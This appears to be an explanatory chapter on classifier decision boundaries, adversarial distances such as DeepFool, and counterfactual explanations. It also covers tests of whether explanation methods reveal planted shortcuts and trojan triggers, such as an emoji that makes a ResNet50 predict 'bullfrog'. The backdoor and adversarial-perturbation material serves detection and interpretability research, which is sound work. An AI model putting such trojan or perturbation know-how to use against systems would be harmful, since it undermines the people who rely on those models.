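The boundary between classes i and j is the set of inputs where F(x) = 0. The logit for i is higher on one side, and the logit for j is higher on the other. With more than two classes, a tie between i and j is a decision boundary only if no other logit is higher. If "cat" and "crab" are tied for a photograph but "dog" has the highest logit, the network predicts "dog" on both sides of the tie.

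### Distance to a flat boundary

The gradient ∇F points in the direction in which F rises fastest, which is at right angles to the boundary. If F is a weighted sum of the inputs, the shortest way to the boundary is a straight line along this direction. F changes by ‖∇F‖ (the length of the gradient) for each unit of distance, so

distance = |F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖

For the two-input wolf classifier, F is the score s = x1 + 3·x2 − 2, and its gradient is (1, 3), with a length of √10, or about 3.16. The husky in the snow has a score of 0.9, so it lies 0.9/√10, or about 0.28, from the boundary. The nearest point on the boundary is (0.11, 0.63), where shape (x1) is lower by 0.09 and snow (x2) by 0.27. Snow changes three times as much as shape because its weight in the score is three times as large. Lowering snow alone from 0.9 to 0.6 would also reach the boundary, but lowering shape alone would not, because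 shape is only 0.2 and would have to fall by 0.9.

The second wolf classifier, t = 3·x1 + x2 − 2, has a different boundary from the first, although feature visualization could not distinguish the two. The same photograph lies about 0.16 from this boundary, on the "husky" side.

These distances depend on the scale of each input. If snow ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, its weight would be 0.03, and the nearest point on the boundary would be 0.9 away, almost entirely in the direction of shape. The classifier would make the same predictions, but shape would seem to matter most. Pixels all share one scale, so this is a smaller problem for photographs than for loan applications, which combine incomes with ages.

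A network's boundaries determine its answer to every input, but they do not show the internal steps that produce that answer. One network might compute x1 + 3·x2 in a single unit, while another with identical boundaries computes x1 + x2 in one unit and 2·x2 in a second, then adds them. Similarly, Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, but a model that carried the 1, as schoolchildren do, would also answer 95. If both methods always gave the right sum, the boundaries would not show which one a model used.

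### Distance to a curved boundary

In a deep network the gradient changes from place to place, so the formula gives only an estimate of the distance to the boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) therefore applies the formula repeatedly, moving the image by the estimated distance and computing a new gradient there, until the predicted class changes.

Suppose a score F depends only on the amount of snow x, with F = x² − 0.25, and a photograph has x = 1. The score is 0.75 and the gradient is 2, so the first estimate of the distance to the boundary is 0.75/2 = 0.375. A step of that length brings x to 0.625, where the score is still above zero. The second step brings x to 0.5125 and the third to 0.5002. The boundary is at x = 0.5, so the true distance is 0.5 and the first estimate was a quarter too short.

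With several classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class at every step and moves toward the closest boundary, which may not be the one with the second-highest class. If the logits for dog, cat and crab are 2, 1 and 0, the gap between dog and cat is 1 and the gap between dog and crab is 2. If the cat gap closes by 2 per unit of distance and the crab gap by 10, the boundary with cat is 0.5 units away and the boundary with crab is only 0.2 units away.

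On ImageNet photographs, DeepFool changed GoogLeNet's prediction by altering each image by an average of 0.19% of its norm. An earlier method that takes a single gradient step needed 4.7%, about 25 times as much. A search that crosses the boundary proves that the boundary is at most that far away, but a better search might find a closer point, so a poor search can make a network appear robust when it isn't. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool may miss the nearest point.

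Curvature measures how sharply a boundary bends. A straight line has a curvature of 0, and a circle of radius 2 has a curvature of 1/2. A boundary in many dimensions can bend differently in different directions, as a saddle does, so it has a separate curvature for each direction. By the convention in the studies below, curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the image, like the wall of a round room around someone inside, and negative where it bends away from it.

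### Projections and slices

The wolf classifier's decision boundary is easy to draw because the classifier has only two inputs. With x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical, the boundary is a straight line that falls from x2 = 0.67 at the left edge to x2 = 0.33 at the right. The boundary of an image classifier can't be drawn this way, because even a color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers and a flat plot has only two axes.

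One solution is to project the photographs onto a flat map. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP turn each photograph into a dot and keep similar photographs together where possible. They cannot preserve all the distances, so photographs that are far apart may land on the same spot. For example, a crude projection of the wolf data that keeps shape but drops snow would put a husky on snow and the same husky on grass at the same point, even though the classifier labels them differently. *DeepView* (2019) adds that a standard projection of images may preserve differences in brightness rather than the properties that distinguish objects.

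A map of dots also has gaps, and the boundary usually runs through them. To fill the gaps, researchers use an inverse projection, which generates an image for every spot on the map. The classifier labels each image, and the label sets the spot's color. The result is called a decision map. *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (Wang and Telea, 2024) found that the generated images always lie on a single two-dimensional surface within the space of all images, so the map shows only where the true boundaries cross that surface.

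In a test with three-dimensional data, three methods each mapped only one surface and showed nothing about the points off it, even though users might well ask the model to classify such points. A follow-up study, *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, found that smoother surfaces lie farther from the real data. In *LCIP*, Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026) let users pull the surface toward a photograph of their choice with a slider, so they can explore more of the space, though still one surface at a time.

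The other solution is to take a flat slice through the space of images, run the network on a grid of points in the slice, and color each point by the class the network predicts. The drawing isn't distorted, because its scale is the same everywhere. But a slice through the space of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, covers only two of 3,072 dimensions, so what the drawing shows depends almost entirely on which slice is chosen.

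Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, tried slices through images with shuffled pixels and got large, smooth areas with few interesting features. They prove that a network's output is nearly constant over most of the input space if it changes slowly enough with the input, though ordinary networks are probably too sensitive for this guarantee to be informative. They then cut their slices through three real photographs:

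x = x_1 + a·(x_2 − x_1) + b·(x_3 − x_1)

Here x_1, x_2 and x_3 are the photographs, and a and b are the coordinates on the drawing. These slices showed clear regions for different classes. Most points in the slices are blends of the photographs, such as a double exposure of an airplane and a frog. The drawing correctly shows how the network classifies these blends, but few users will ever submit such an image.

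### How close the boundary is

A photograph that lies close to a decision boundary could be vulnerable in one direction or in many. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured this on CIFAR-10 using two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70. It covered an ordinary version of each and one with adversarial training, which includes images altered to fool the network.

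They chose 100 test photographs, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly. For each photograph, they searched for the shortest change that produced any wrong answer. Next they searched for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, then at right angles to both, and so on, until they had 50 directions. All pixel values had to stay within the valid range.

The second search would fail on the wolf classifier, because the score stays at 0.9 however far the input moves along (3, −1), the direction at right angles to (1, 3). A single flat boundary can't be reached in any direction at right angles to the shortest one. If the boundary is close in 50 such directions, either it bends or boundaries with several different classes lie nearby.

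The table shows the accuracy of the two ResNet-50 networks after changes of increasing length, along the first and the tenth direction.

| Length of change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
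| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the photograph, alters each pixel value by about one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. A change of this length along the first direction made nearly all of the ordinary network's predictions wrong, and one along the tenth direction made about nine in ten wrong.

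Paiton and colleagues also tested random combinations of the directions they had found. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, with most of the growth in the first few. Occasionally the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either of them, but it was generally close to each photograph throughout a large region. This is evidence against the older ideas that the images that fool a network are isolated exceptions and that the boundary comes close only in sharp spikes.

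The search covered 50 of 3,072 dimensions, and like DeepFool it gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. The researchers also left out random directions in which the image reached the limits of the pixel range before reaching the boundary. This excluded up to 60% of the directions for the ordinary network, so the average distance is probably somewhat larger than reported.

The same experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, showed similar trends, but the boundary was much farther away. In regions of six directions around a digit, the ordinary network's boundary lay outside the valid range 90% of the time. The boundary's closeness on CIFAR-10 is therefore partly due to the data.

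### What adversarial training changes

How a network was trained affected its boundaries far more than its design or accuracy did. The ordinary ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70 had similar distances to their boundaries. Among the adversarially trained networks, the WideResNet's boundary was farther away, but this difference was small compared with the effect of adversarial training. Both designs belong to the same family of convolutional networks, so the result may not hold for transformers.

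The table shows the gain in distance. After a change of length 0.5 along the first direction, the ordinary network got every photograph wrong, while the adversarially trained one still got 65% right. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 4.4 percentage points.

Adversarial training also flattened the boundary, both near the photographs and between pairs of test photographs. The boundary bent more in the directions the search had found than in random directions, and the difference between ordinary and adversarial training was also larger in those directions. At every measured point, the boundary bent toward the photograph in some directions and away from it in others. For the ordinary network, bending away tended to prevail.

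Measuring curvature requires second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. Most networks use functions with sharp corners, where second derivatives don't exist, so the team trained versions with smooth functions. The main analysis covered 50 photographs and ten directions for each, while the check on WideResNet-70 covered only ten photographs and eight directions. Earlier studies had used several conflicting formulas, one of which did not divide by the length of the gradient. With that formula, doubling all the logits would double the measured curvature even though the boundary would not move.

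The altered photographs also look different for the two kinds of network. For the adversarially trained network, the changes became noticeable at around the 20th direction, and some of them made sense to people. For example, ships that the network misclassified as cars had gained wheel-like shapes. For the ordinary network, the changes were still hard to see at the 50th direction, which is a problem for using the nearest changed input as an explanation.

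Paiton and colleagues also report that adversarial training puts a wider variety of classes near each photograph, so the neighboring classes are less often the ones most similar to it in meaning. The evidence for this is weaker. In ResNet-50, the variety increased for eight of the ten classes, and cats had one of the largest increases. In WideResNet-70, it increased for only six classes and fell for cats.

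### Whether retraining gives the same boundary

Training starts from random weights, so retraining a network produces a different one. If the decision boundary changes each time, an explanation based on one network's boundary may not hold for the retrained network.

Somepalli and colleagues trained several network designs repeatedly on CIFAR-10 and compared the trained networks on slices that each pass through three photographs. Their reproducibility score is the share of points on a slice that two networks classify the same way, averaged over 500 slices with 2,500 points each. The table gives the scores for pairs of networks with the same design, trained with the same standard method.

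| Design | Same answer on slices | Accuracy on test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Two ResNet-18 networks with 95.3% accuracy are each wrong on only 4.7% of the test photographs, so they must agree on at least 90.6% of them. On the slices, they agreed on 83.7% of the points. Retrained networks evidently agree less often on points between photographs than on the photographs themselves, and comparing their test results would not show this.

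The convolutional designs had similar boundaries, while those of the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer looked different. This is compatible with the finding that design mattered little, because Paiton and colleagues compared two closely related designs and measured how far away the boundary was, not which classes lay where. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 and the vision transformer make similar predictions on test data but draw dramatically different boundaries. The claim of similar predictions seems inconsistent with the accuracies in their table, 95.3% and 75.5%, which mean the two networks can agree on at most about 80% of the test photographs. Some of the differences between their boundaries may therefore be mistakes by the less accurate network.

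Wider networks, which have more channels in each layer, were more reproducible. The least reproducible network was one just large enough to fit its training examples when a fifth of them had wrong labels. Its regions broke into many small fragments that changed with every run. Much narrower and much wider networks had fewer, more stable regions.

Later work suggests that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in other ways. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) notes that two equally accurate models can have different boundaries, and that changing a single bit of the starting weights can lead to a very different network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured the share of inputs for which one can prove that no small change will alter the model's answer. Over ten training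 runs, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8% and a gap of 83% between the best and worst run. For comparison, the accuracy of ResNet50 on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.1% over 50 runs in an earlier study.

On handwritten digits, by contrast, Paiton and colleagues found that the measured distance varied less between five training runs than between images. These findings are compatible, because a proof can fail even when the boundary is far away, if the proof method is too crude to show this. How much boundaries move from run to run probably depends on both the measure and the network. For CIFAR-10, Paiton and colleagues examined only one training run of each network.

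### Language models

A language model can act as a classifier if the prompt contains labeled examples. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave models pairs of numbers, each with one of two labels, and asked for the label of a new pair. They repeated the question for every point on a 50-by-50 grid. Because each input is just two numbers, the boundary can be plotted without a projection or a slice.

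In the simplest task, a straight line separates the two groups, and standard classifiers found a smooth boundary. The six language models in the main comparison, including GPT-4o, produced ragged regions even with 128 examples, with patches of one answer inside areas of the other. Larger models were generally more accurate, but their boundaries were not smoother. Giving Llama-2-7B more examples also generally improved its accuracy without smoothing its boundary. Shuffling the examples or renaming the labels moved the boundary. Storing the model's weights with 4 bits each instead of 8 changed answers where the model had been least certain.

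Further training on the 128 examples did not smooth the boundaries. Training on 1,000 other artificial classification tasks did, if it changed the attention layers or the layer that converts words into vectors, but changing only the last layer had little effect. After training on straight-line tasks alone, Llama-3-8B also drew smoother boundaries for circles, crescents, and tasks with three or four classes. These models are now far behind the best ones, so the ragged boundaries may not be typical of current systems. But they show that a model can answer most test questions correctly and still switch its answer after small changes to the input or to the order of the examples.

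When a model writes free text, every possible response counts as a class. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, calculate that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model has about 10^169,790 of them. By their definition, a prompt lies on the boundary if its two most probable responses are equally probable. They measure how far a prompt is from this condition with

Φ(x) = (log P(y_1 | x) − log P(y_2 | x))²

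where y_1 and y_2 are the two most probable responses. If these have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, Φ is about 0.48, and on the boundary it is 0. Because nobody can list all the responses, they sample a few thousand and use the two most probable ones in the sample.

The estimate is rough. With 10,000 samples, the error relative to an estimate from 20,000 samples was below 64 in about 90% of cases. A value of 64 means that one response is about 3,000 times as probable as the other, so an error of that size can make a prompt on the boundary look very far from it.

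Liang and colleagues also compared language models before and after training to refuse harmful requests, using 2,500 samples for each prompt. On prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, Φ was lower and more even after training. They interpret this as the removal of narrow regions in which the model had confidently given harmful answers. But Φ compares only the probabilities of the top two responses, not their content. Two refusals with slightly different wording count as different responses, so a prompt can lie exactly on a boundary even if the model is almost certain to refuse.

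## Counterfactual explanations and where they mislead

A counterfactual explanation states what a model would have predicted if some inputs had been different and the rest had stayed the same. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year and would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. This gives the applicant a specific point on the other side of the decision boundary, which is more useful than the distance to the boundary because it can be described in a sentence.

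Counterfactual explanations were proposed for people affected by automated decisions, who may want to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. A lender, for example, can explain a decision this way without revealing how its model works, and the applicant doesn't have to understand the model.

A counterfactual explanation is also easy to check, since anyone with access to the model can run it on the changed input. In that narrow sense it is faithful by construction, unlike a feature visualization or an attention map. But the applicant in the example also takes the explanation to mean that the loan was refused "because" of income, which the check doesn't establish. If paying off a credit card would also have secured the loan, the refusal depended on more than income.

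### Searching for a nearby input

Let x be the original input, f(x) the model's score for it and y′ the score one would like to see instead. Wachter and colleagues look for the changed input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ of [ λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

The first term measures how far the model's score is from the target, and is zero once the target is reached. The second term, d, is the distance between the changed input and the original. λ sets how much reaching the target counts compared with staying close, and in practice the search raises λ step by step until the score is close enough. The model's weights stay fixed, as they do in feature visualization, but here the distance term penalizes moving far from a real input.

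The two-input wolf classifier, s = x1 + 3·x2 − 2, shows why λ has to grow. The husky in the snow has a shape of x1 = 0.2 and snow of x2 = 0.9, and its score of 0.9 makes it a "wolf". The target score is 0, where the answer changes to "husky". With the squared straight-line distance as d, the best compromise for each λ is:

| λ | Shape | Snow | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 0.765 | 0.45 |
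| 1 | 0.118 | 0.655 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.633 | 0.01 |

The classifier still labels all three inputs "wolf", though only just in the last row. As λ grows, the solution approaches (0.11, 0.63), the nearest point on the boundary. The classifier would have predicted "husky" if the animal had looked a little less wolf-like and there had been 30% less snow.

A simpler counterfactual is (0.2, 0.6), which removes a third of the snow and leaves the shape unchanged. Changing only the shape never changes the prediction, since even a shape of 0 leaves a score of 0.7. This failure shows the classifier's reliance on snow better than either counterfactual does, because we would expect the animal's shape to matter most. But we can be certain that no change in shape would work only because the formula is short. In a large network, a search may miss a counterfactual that exists.

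A counterfactual should also change the input as little as possible. The Substack author harrymayne1 gives the example of a model that rates a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease, but would switch to low risk at 110. It is also true that the model would rate the patient as low risk at 80, but this reveals much less about where the decision boundary is.

### What counts as close

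The counterfactual a person sees depends on how distance is measured. Measured in a straight line, (0.11, 0.63) is 0.28 from the husky photograph and (0.2, 0.6) is 0.30 away, so the search returns the first. Adding up the changes in each input instead gives distances of 0.36 and 0.30, so the search returns the second. This sum tends to favor counterfactuals that leave most inputs unchanged, which are easier to put into words. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend it, after dividing each change by how much that input typically varies so that incomes in pounds and ages in years are comparable.

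They tried several distances on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. The search asked what would have to differ for the prediction to be exactly average. For one white student with a below-average prediction, the answers were:

| Distance | GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| (Original values) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
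| Squared changes | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first distance produces an impossible GPA because GPAs span a much smaller range than exam scores, so a change that is large for a GPA adds little to the distance. The last distance gives usable advice, which is to score 34.9 on the exam. All three distances produce counterfactuals that describe the network correctly.

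The search also treated race as a continuous number at first and proposed values such as −0.4. The researchers then allowed only the two values in the data, white and black, and kept the solution closer to the student's original data. For both black students in their examples, the counterfactual now changed the student's race to white, whichever distance measure they used. One of these students would have received an average prediction if the student had been white and had an LSAT score of 33.5. Every change adds distance, so the search would have changed race only if that helped to reach the target. The prediction therefore depended on race.

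A feature can affect a model's predictions even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. The counterfactuals for the white students left race alone, although they came from the same network. The counterfactual that removes a third of the snow leaves shape unchanged, but with snow at 0.65, lowering the husky's shape from 0.2 to 0.05 would change the wolf classifier's answer. So an auditor who finds no change to race in a hundred counterfactuals has not shown that the model ignores race. Wachter and colleagues themselves expect large statistical analyses to be better at uncovering systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

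### When the nearest change is invisible

The objective above is awkward for image classifiers because the smallest change that alters an image's class is usually too small to see. DeepFool, the boundary search from the previous section, looks for such a change, which Wachter and colleagues describe as "a counterfactual by a different name". If a network mistook a husky for a wolf, the search would return a photograph that looks identical to the original but that the network labels correctly.

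That explanation is faithful, and it shows that the network is fragile, but it doesn't show whether the snow mattered. A different counterfactual is unlikely to help, because Paiton and colleagues found that for an ordinary network even the fiftieth separate direction to the boundary produced changes that were hard to see.

Wachter and colleagues suggest that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They argue that a counterfactual should describe the closest *possible* world, and for photographs, being possible matters at least as much as being close. In 2017 they thought counterfactuals could not be used reliably on images until researchers could better describe what real images are like.

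One way around the problem is to retrain the network adversarially. The smallest change that alters a prediction is then larger and sometimes meaningful, as with the ships that acquired wheels as they were turned into cars. But the explanation describes the retrained network and gives little information about the ordinary one that someone may already be using.

### What realism adds to the explanation

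The other way is to restrict the search to realistic inputs, usually with a generator like the one that made feature visualizations look like photographs. The search then looks for the smallest change to the short list of numbers that the generator takes as input. The result has the same weakness as those visualizations, because it depends on the generator as well as on the model being explained.

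Suppose a generator has learned only from photographs in which wolves stand on snow and huskies on grass, so that it always gives snow and wolf-like shape the same value. Take a photograph of a wolf in deep snow at (0.9, 0.9) and the two wolf classifiers from earlier, s = x1 + 3·x2 − 2, which relies mostly on snow, and t = 3·x1 + x2 − 2, which relies mostly on shape. Both give this photograph a score of 1.6. Without the generator, the nearest counterfactuals are

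- (0.74, 0.42) for s, which mainly removes snow
- (0.42, 0.74) for t, which mainly makes the animal less wolf-like

With the generator, both classifiers get the same counterfactual, (0.5, 0.5). The picture would be more realistic than either of the others, but it would no longer show which classifier has the fault.

Even with a good generator, researchers must still choose how to measure distance. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2026) point out that the space of short lists of numbers is usually greatly simplified, and that most of the data's complexity is in the part of the generator that turns a list into an output. Two lists can therefore be close together and produce very different outputs, and a straight path between them can pass through lists that produce unnatural ones. Their method measures distance by changes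 in the generator's output and in the classifier. This takes more account of the model under study, but the generator still determines the set of realistic alternatives.

A counterfactual can also be unrealistic if it ignores how inputs affect each other outside the model. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of pounds to three times their years in the current job, and requires a total of 60. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and five years in the job gets 45. The counterfactual is an income of £45,000, which raises the total to 60. But if the applicant changes jobs to earn that salary, their years in the job drop to zero and the total is 45 again.

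The explanation described the model accurately but was bad advice. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out such connections between inputs. They argue that accurate causal models are very hard to build and to explain to the public, and that treating inputs as independent is reasonable when a person wants to check the file for errors. For example, a wrongly recorded income can be corrected without a change of job. However, they suggest calculating changes in income and career together where that is more realistic. Whether a counterfactual misleads therefore depends partly on whether the applicant uses it to contest the decision or to plan for the next one.

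### Many counterfactuals for one input

Every point on the line x1 + 3·x2 = 2 is a counterfactual for the husky in the snow. One of them, (0.5, 0.5), describes an animal that looks *more* like a wolf than the original, with a little over half as much snow, and the classifier labels it "husky". Shown alone, this counterfactual could suggest that looking more like a wolf makes the classifier less likely to predict "wolf".

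Wachter and colleagues' search can find different counterfactuals when it starts from different random inputs, and they propose offering people several of them. A single counterfactual may involve changing something the person can't change, such as their age, when a change in savings would also have worked. Offering several is sensible, but a model with many inputs has far more counterfactuals than anyone can read, so whoever selects the ones to show decides which of the model's dependencies the applicant learns about.

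### Retraining

The smallest counterfactuals are also the most fragile, because they lie right on the boundary. If retraining changed the constant in the wolf classifier from −2 to −1.9, the photograph with a third less snow would score 0.1 and be classified as a wolf again. Similarly, an applicant who spent a year raising their income to exactly £45,000 could still be refused if retraining moved the threshold slightly. The boundaries of real networks move more than this. In experiments by Somepalli and colleagues, two ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their training run disagreed on about 16% of the points between photographs.

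Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, studied how much the search for counterfactuals depends on the training run. They used large pretrained networks, which they left unchanged, to turn images and texts into lists of numbers (representations). They then trained a final layer, called a head, that computes weighted sums on top of these networks. For each test example, they searched for a shift in the representation that would change the predicted class, within a fixed distance and number of steps. The success rate is the share of examples for which they found one.

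They then retrained the heads on the same representations with the same settings, varying only the random starting weights. The table gives the largest differences between runs for some of the combinations they tried.

| Data | Pretrained network | Difference in accuracy | Difference in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Vision transformer | 0 points | 6 points |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet50 | 2 points | 22 points |
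| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Vision transformer | 1 point | 22 points |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | BERT | 0 points | 33 points |
| Film posters with plot summaries | Vision transformer and RoBERTa | 2 points | 59 points |

In the last case, many examples had a nearby counterfactual in one run but not in another, and the runs' accuracy barely reflected this difference. The first row shows that the effect was not uniform.

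The spread is surprising because heads this simple should, in theory, reach roughly the same boundary from any starting point if they train for long enough. Training stopped after at most 100 passes through the data, or earlier if accuracy stopped improving, so longer training might remove some of the instability. Consistent with this, heads closer to the flat boundary with the widest margin between the classes generally had higher success rates and needed smaller changes.

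On MNIST, the choice of pretrained network affected the success rate even more than retraining did. A ResNet50 and a vision transformer differed by 1 point in accuracy but by 65 points in success rate. On the film reviews, X-rays and film posters, the two pretrained networks closest in accuracy differed by 15 to 27 points in success rate, less than the largest differences from retraining a head (33 to 59 points).

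In a separate analysis, Gemou and colleagues tried to predict the success rate and the size of the changes. Accuracy and prediction error explained little of the variation. The estimated distance to the boundary explained far more, and adding local data support improved the predictions further. Local data support is how close an example is to real examples of the target class, measured here by the distance to the twentieth nearest one. The effect of boundary distance is unsurprising, because a search limited to a fixed distance succeeds more often when the boundary is close. The contribution of data support is more interesting, because a prediction can also change in a region with no real examples, and such a change would be a poor explanation.

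These experiments have three limits as evidence about explanations. They changed only the representations, and a changed representation may not correspond to any photograph or review that a person could look at. The success rate measures how often a search finds a counterfactual, not whether one that someone received earlier still holds. The networks also had linear heads, so the size of the effect may differ when a whole network is retrained.

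A high success rate is not necessarily a good sign either. *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* (2025) shows, in theory and in experiments, that nearby counterfactuals tend to become easier to find as a model overfits, or fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. A model may therefore have a small counterfactual for every applicant because overfitting has brought its decision boundary close to all of them.

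An auditor has a further reason for caution, which is that people can build models that give misleading counterfactuals.

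## Tests of whether explanations help to predict and correct models

Researchers can test an explanation method without settling what "faithful" means. They plant a known flaw or rule in a model, give people the explanations, and check whether those people find it. In the two-choice studies of feature visualization, researchers asked people about single units, whereas the experiments below concern the behavior of a whole model.

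### Finding a shortcut in the background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, built their own version of the wolf-and-snow problem. They pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images was 97% accurate at telling sky from bamboo in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds.

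They then compared the heatmaps of 15 methods, including plain gradients and LIME, with an ideal map that highlighted only the background. On a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored below 0.1. Most of the heatmaps therefore revealed the flaw, at least to someone who knew what to look for. The heatmaps did not help to detect wrong training labels. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the heatmap for a mislabeled photograph looked much like the one from a network that had learned the correct label.

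Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. Depending on the heatmap method, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound classifier and 2 or 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the image, yet some still recommended the classifier. They rejected classifiers with other defects more firmly, mainly because the predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely more on heatmaps in tasks where they can't judge the predictions themselves.

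A developer usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this harder case, mainly with networks that estimate a child's age group from hand X-rays. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a background blur to every training image of one age group. They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to other images switched the prediction to that group more than 85% of the time, and as sound if less than 10%.

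On images with the tag, the flawed network's heatmaps highlighted it. But heatmaps from a sound network, which ignored the tag, often highlighted it too. Their similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.46 to 0.61. A developer using these maps might therefore wrongly conclude that the sound network was flawed. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

A developer who has only ordinary images without the tag would have to notice that the flawed network's heatmaps look unusual. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the flawed and sound networks' heatmaps was only 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers' rule of thumb classes as weak. The flaw may therefore have left traces in the heatmaps, but they would be hard to recognize because a developer normally has no sound copy of the network for comparison.

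The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate classifiers. They told only some participants about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median rating, where 5 means "definitely recommend". TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as "stripes". The last method lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

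| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations had an effect: people who didn't know about the cues gave the flawed model a 3 with any of the explanations and a 4 without. But a 3 means undecided, and only people who had TCAV and knew about the cues rejected the model. Like the participants, TCAV is limited to cues that somebody has thought of, because it can't test for any others.

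Researchers still disagree about whether explanations can reveal unknown cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued that some explanations may be effective at detecting them. More recently, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy, a method that groups images by their heatmaps so that a person can look for suspicious groups. The researchers had planted a color cast as the cue in a collection of medical images from several hospitals, but SpRAy grouped the images by a black bar that covered part of a few of them. The bar happened to appear in only one class in this sample, so SpRAy may have found a genuine shortcut, but an auditor who stopped at the first suspicious group would have missed the planted one.

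Other researchers use explanations to correct a model as well as to diagnose it. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person sees photographs next to their counterfactuals and decides which counterfactuals to use for further training. As a control, a "random teacher" accepts or rejects them at random. This matters because extra training images might improve a classifier even if the person's judgment doesn't help.

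### Finding planted triggers

Feature visualization needs no images, so it could in principle uncover a flaw that no test photograph would expose, whereas a heatmap can reveal a trigger only in an image that contains it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this by training 12 flaws, known as trojans, into a ResNet50. The network then classified 96% of images with a certain smiley emoji as "bullfrog". Other triggers were visual styles, such as the texture of jellybeans, or ordinary objects. It classified 31% of photographs containing a fork as "cicada".

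One study tested 16 heatmap methods on images that contained a trigger, which gave the methods an advantage. It measured how well each heatmap matched the trigger's location and compared the results with those of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how the prediction changes, consistently beat the edge detector.

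To test the synthesis methods, 1,000 people looked at pictures made for the affected class, such as "cicada", and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best methods, people averaged less than 50% correct, and none of the methods worked for the visual styles.

How well feature visualization worked depended heavily on how the image was represented. The Fourier version showed no convincing success, although *Feature Visualization* had reported that it produced much better-looking pictures. A version that draws the image with a small network was among the four best methods when it maximized the logit of the affected class. Visualizing the ten inner neurons that contributed most to that logit was less helpful because many of the pictures showed things unrelated to the trigger. The study did not include MACO or VITAL.

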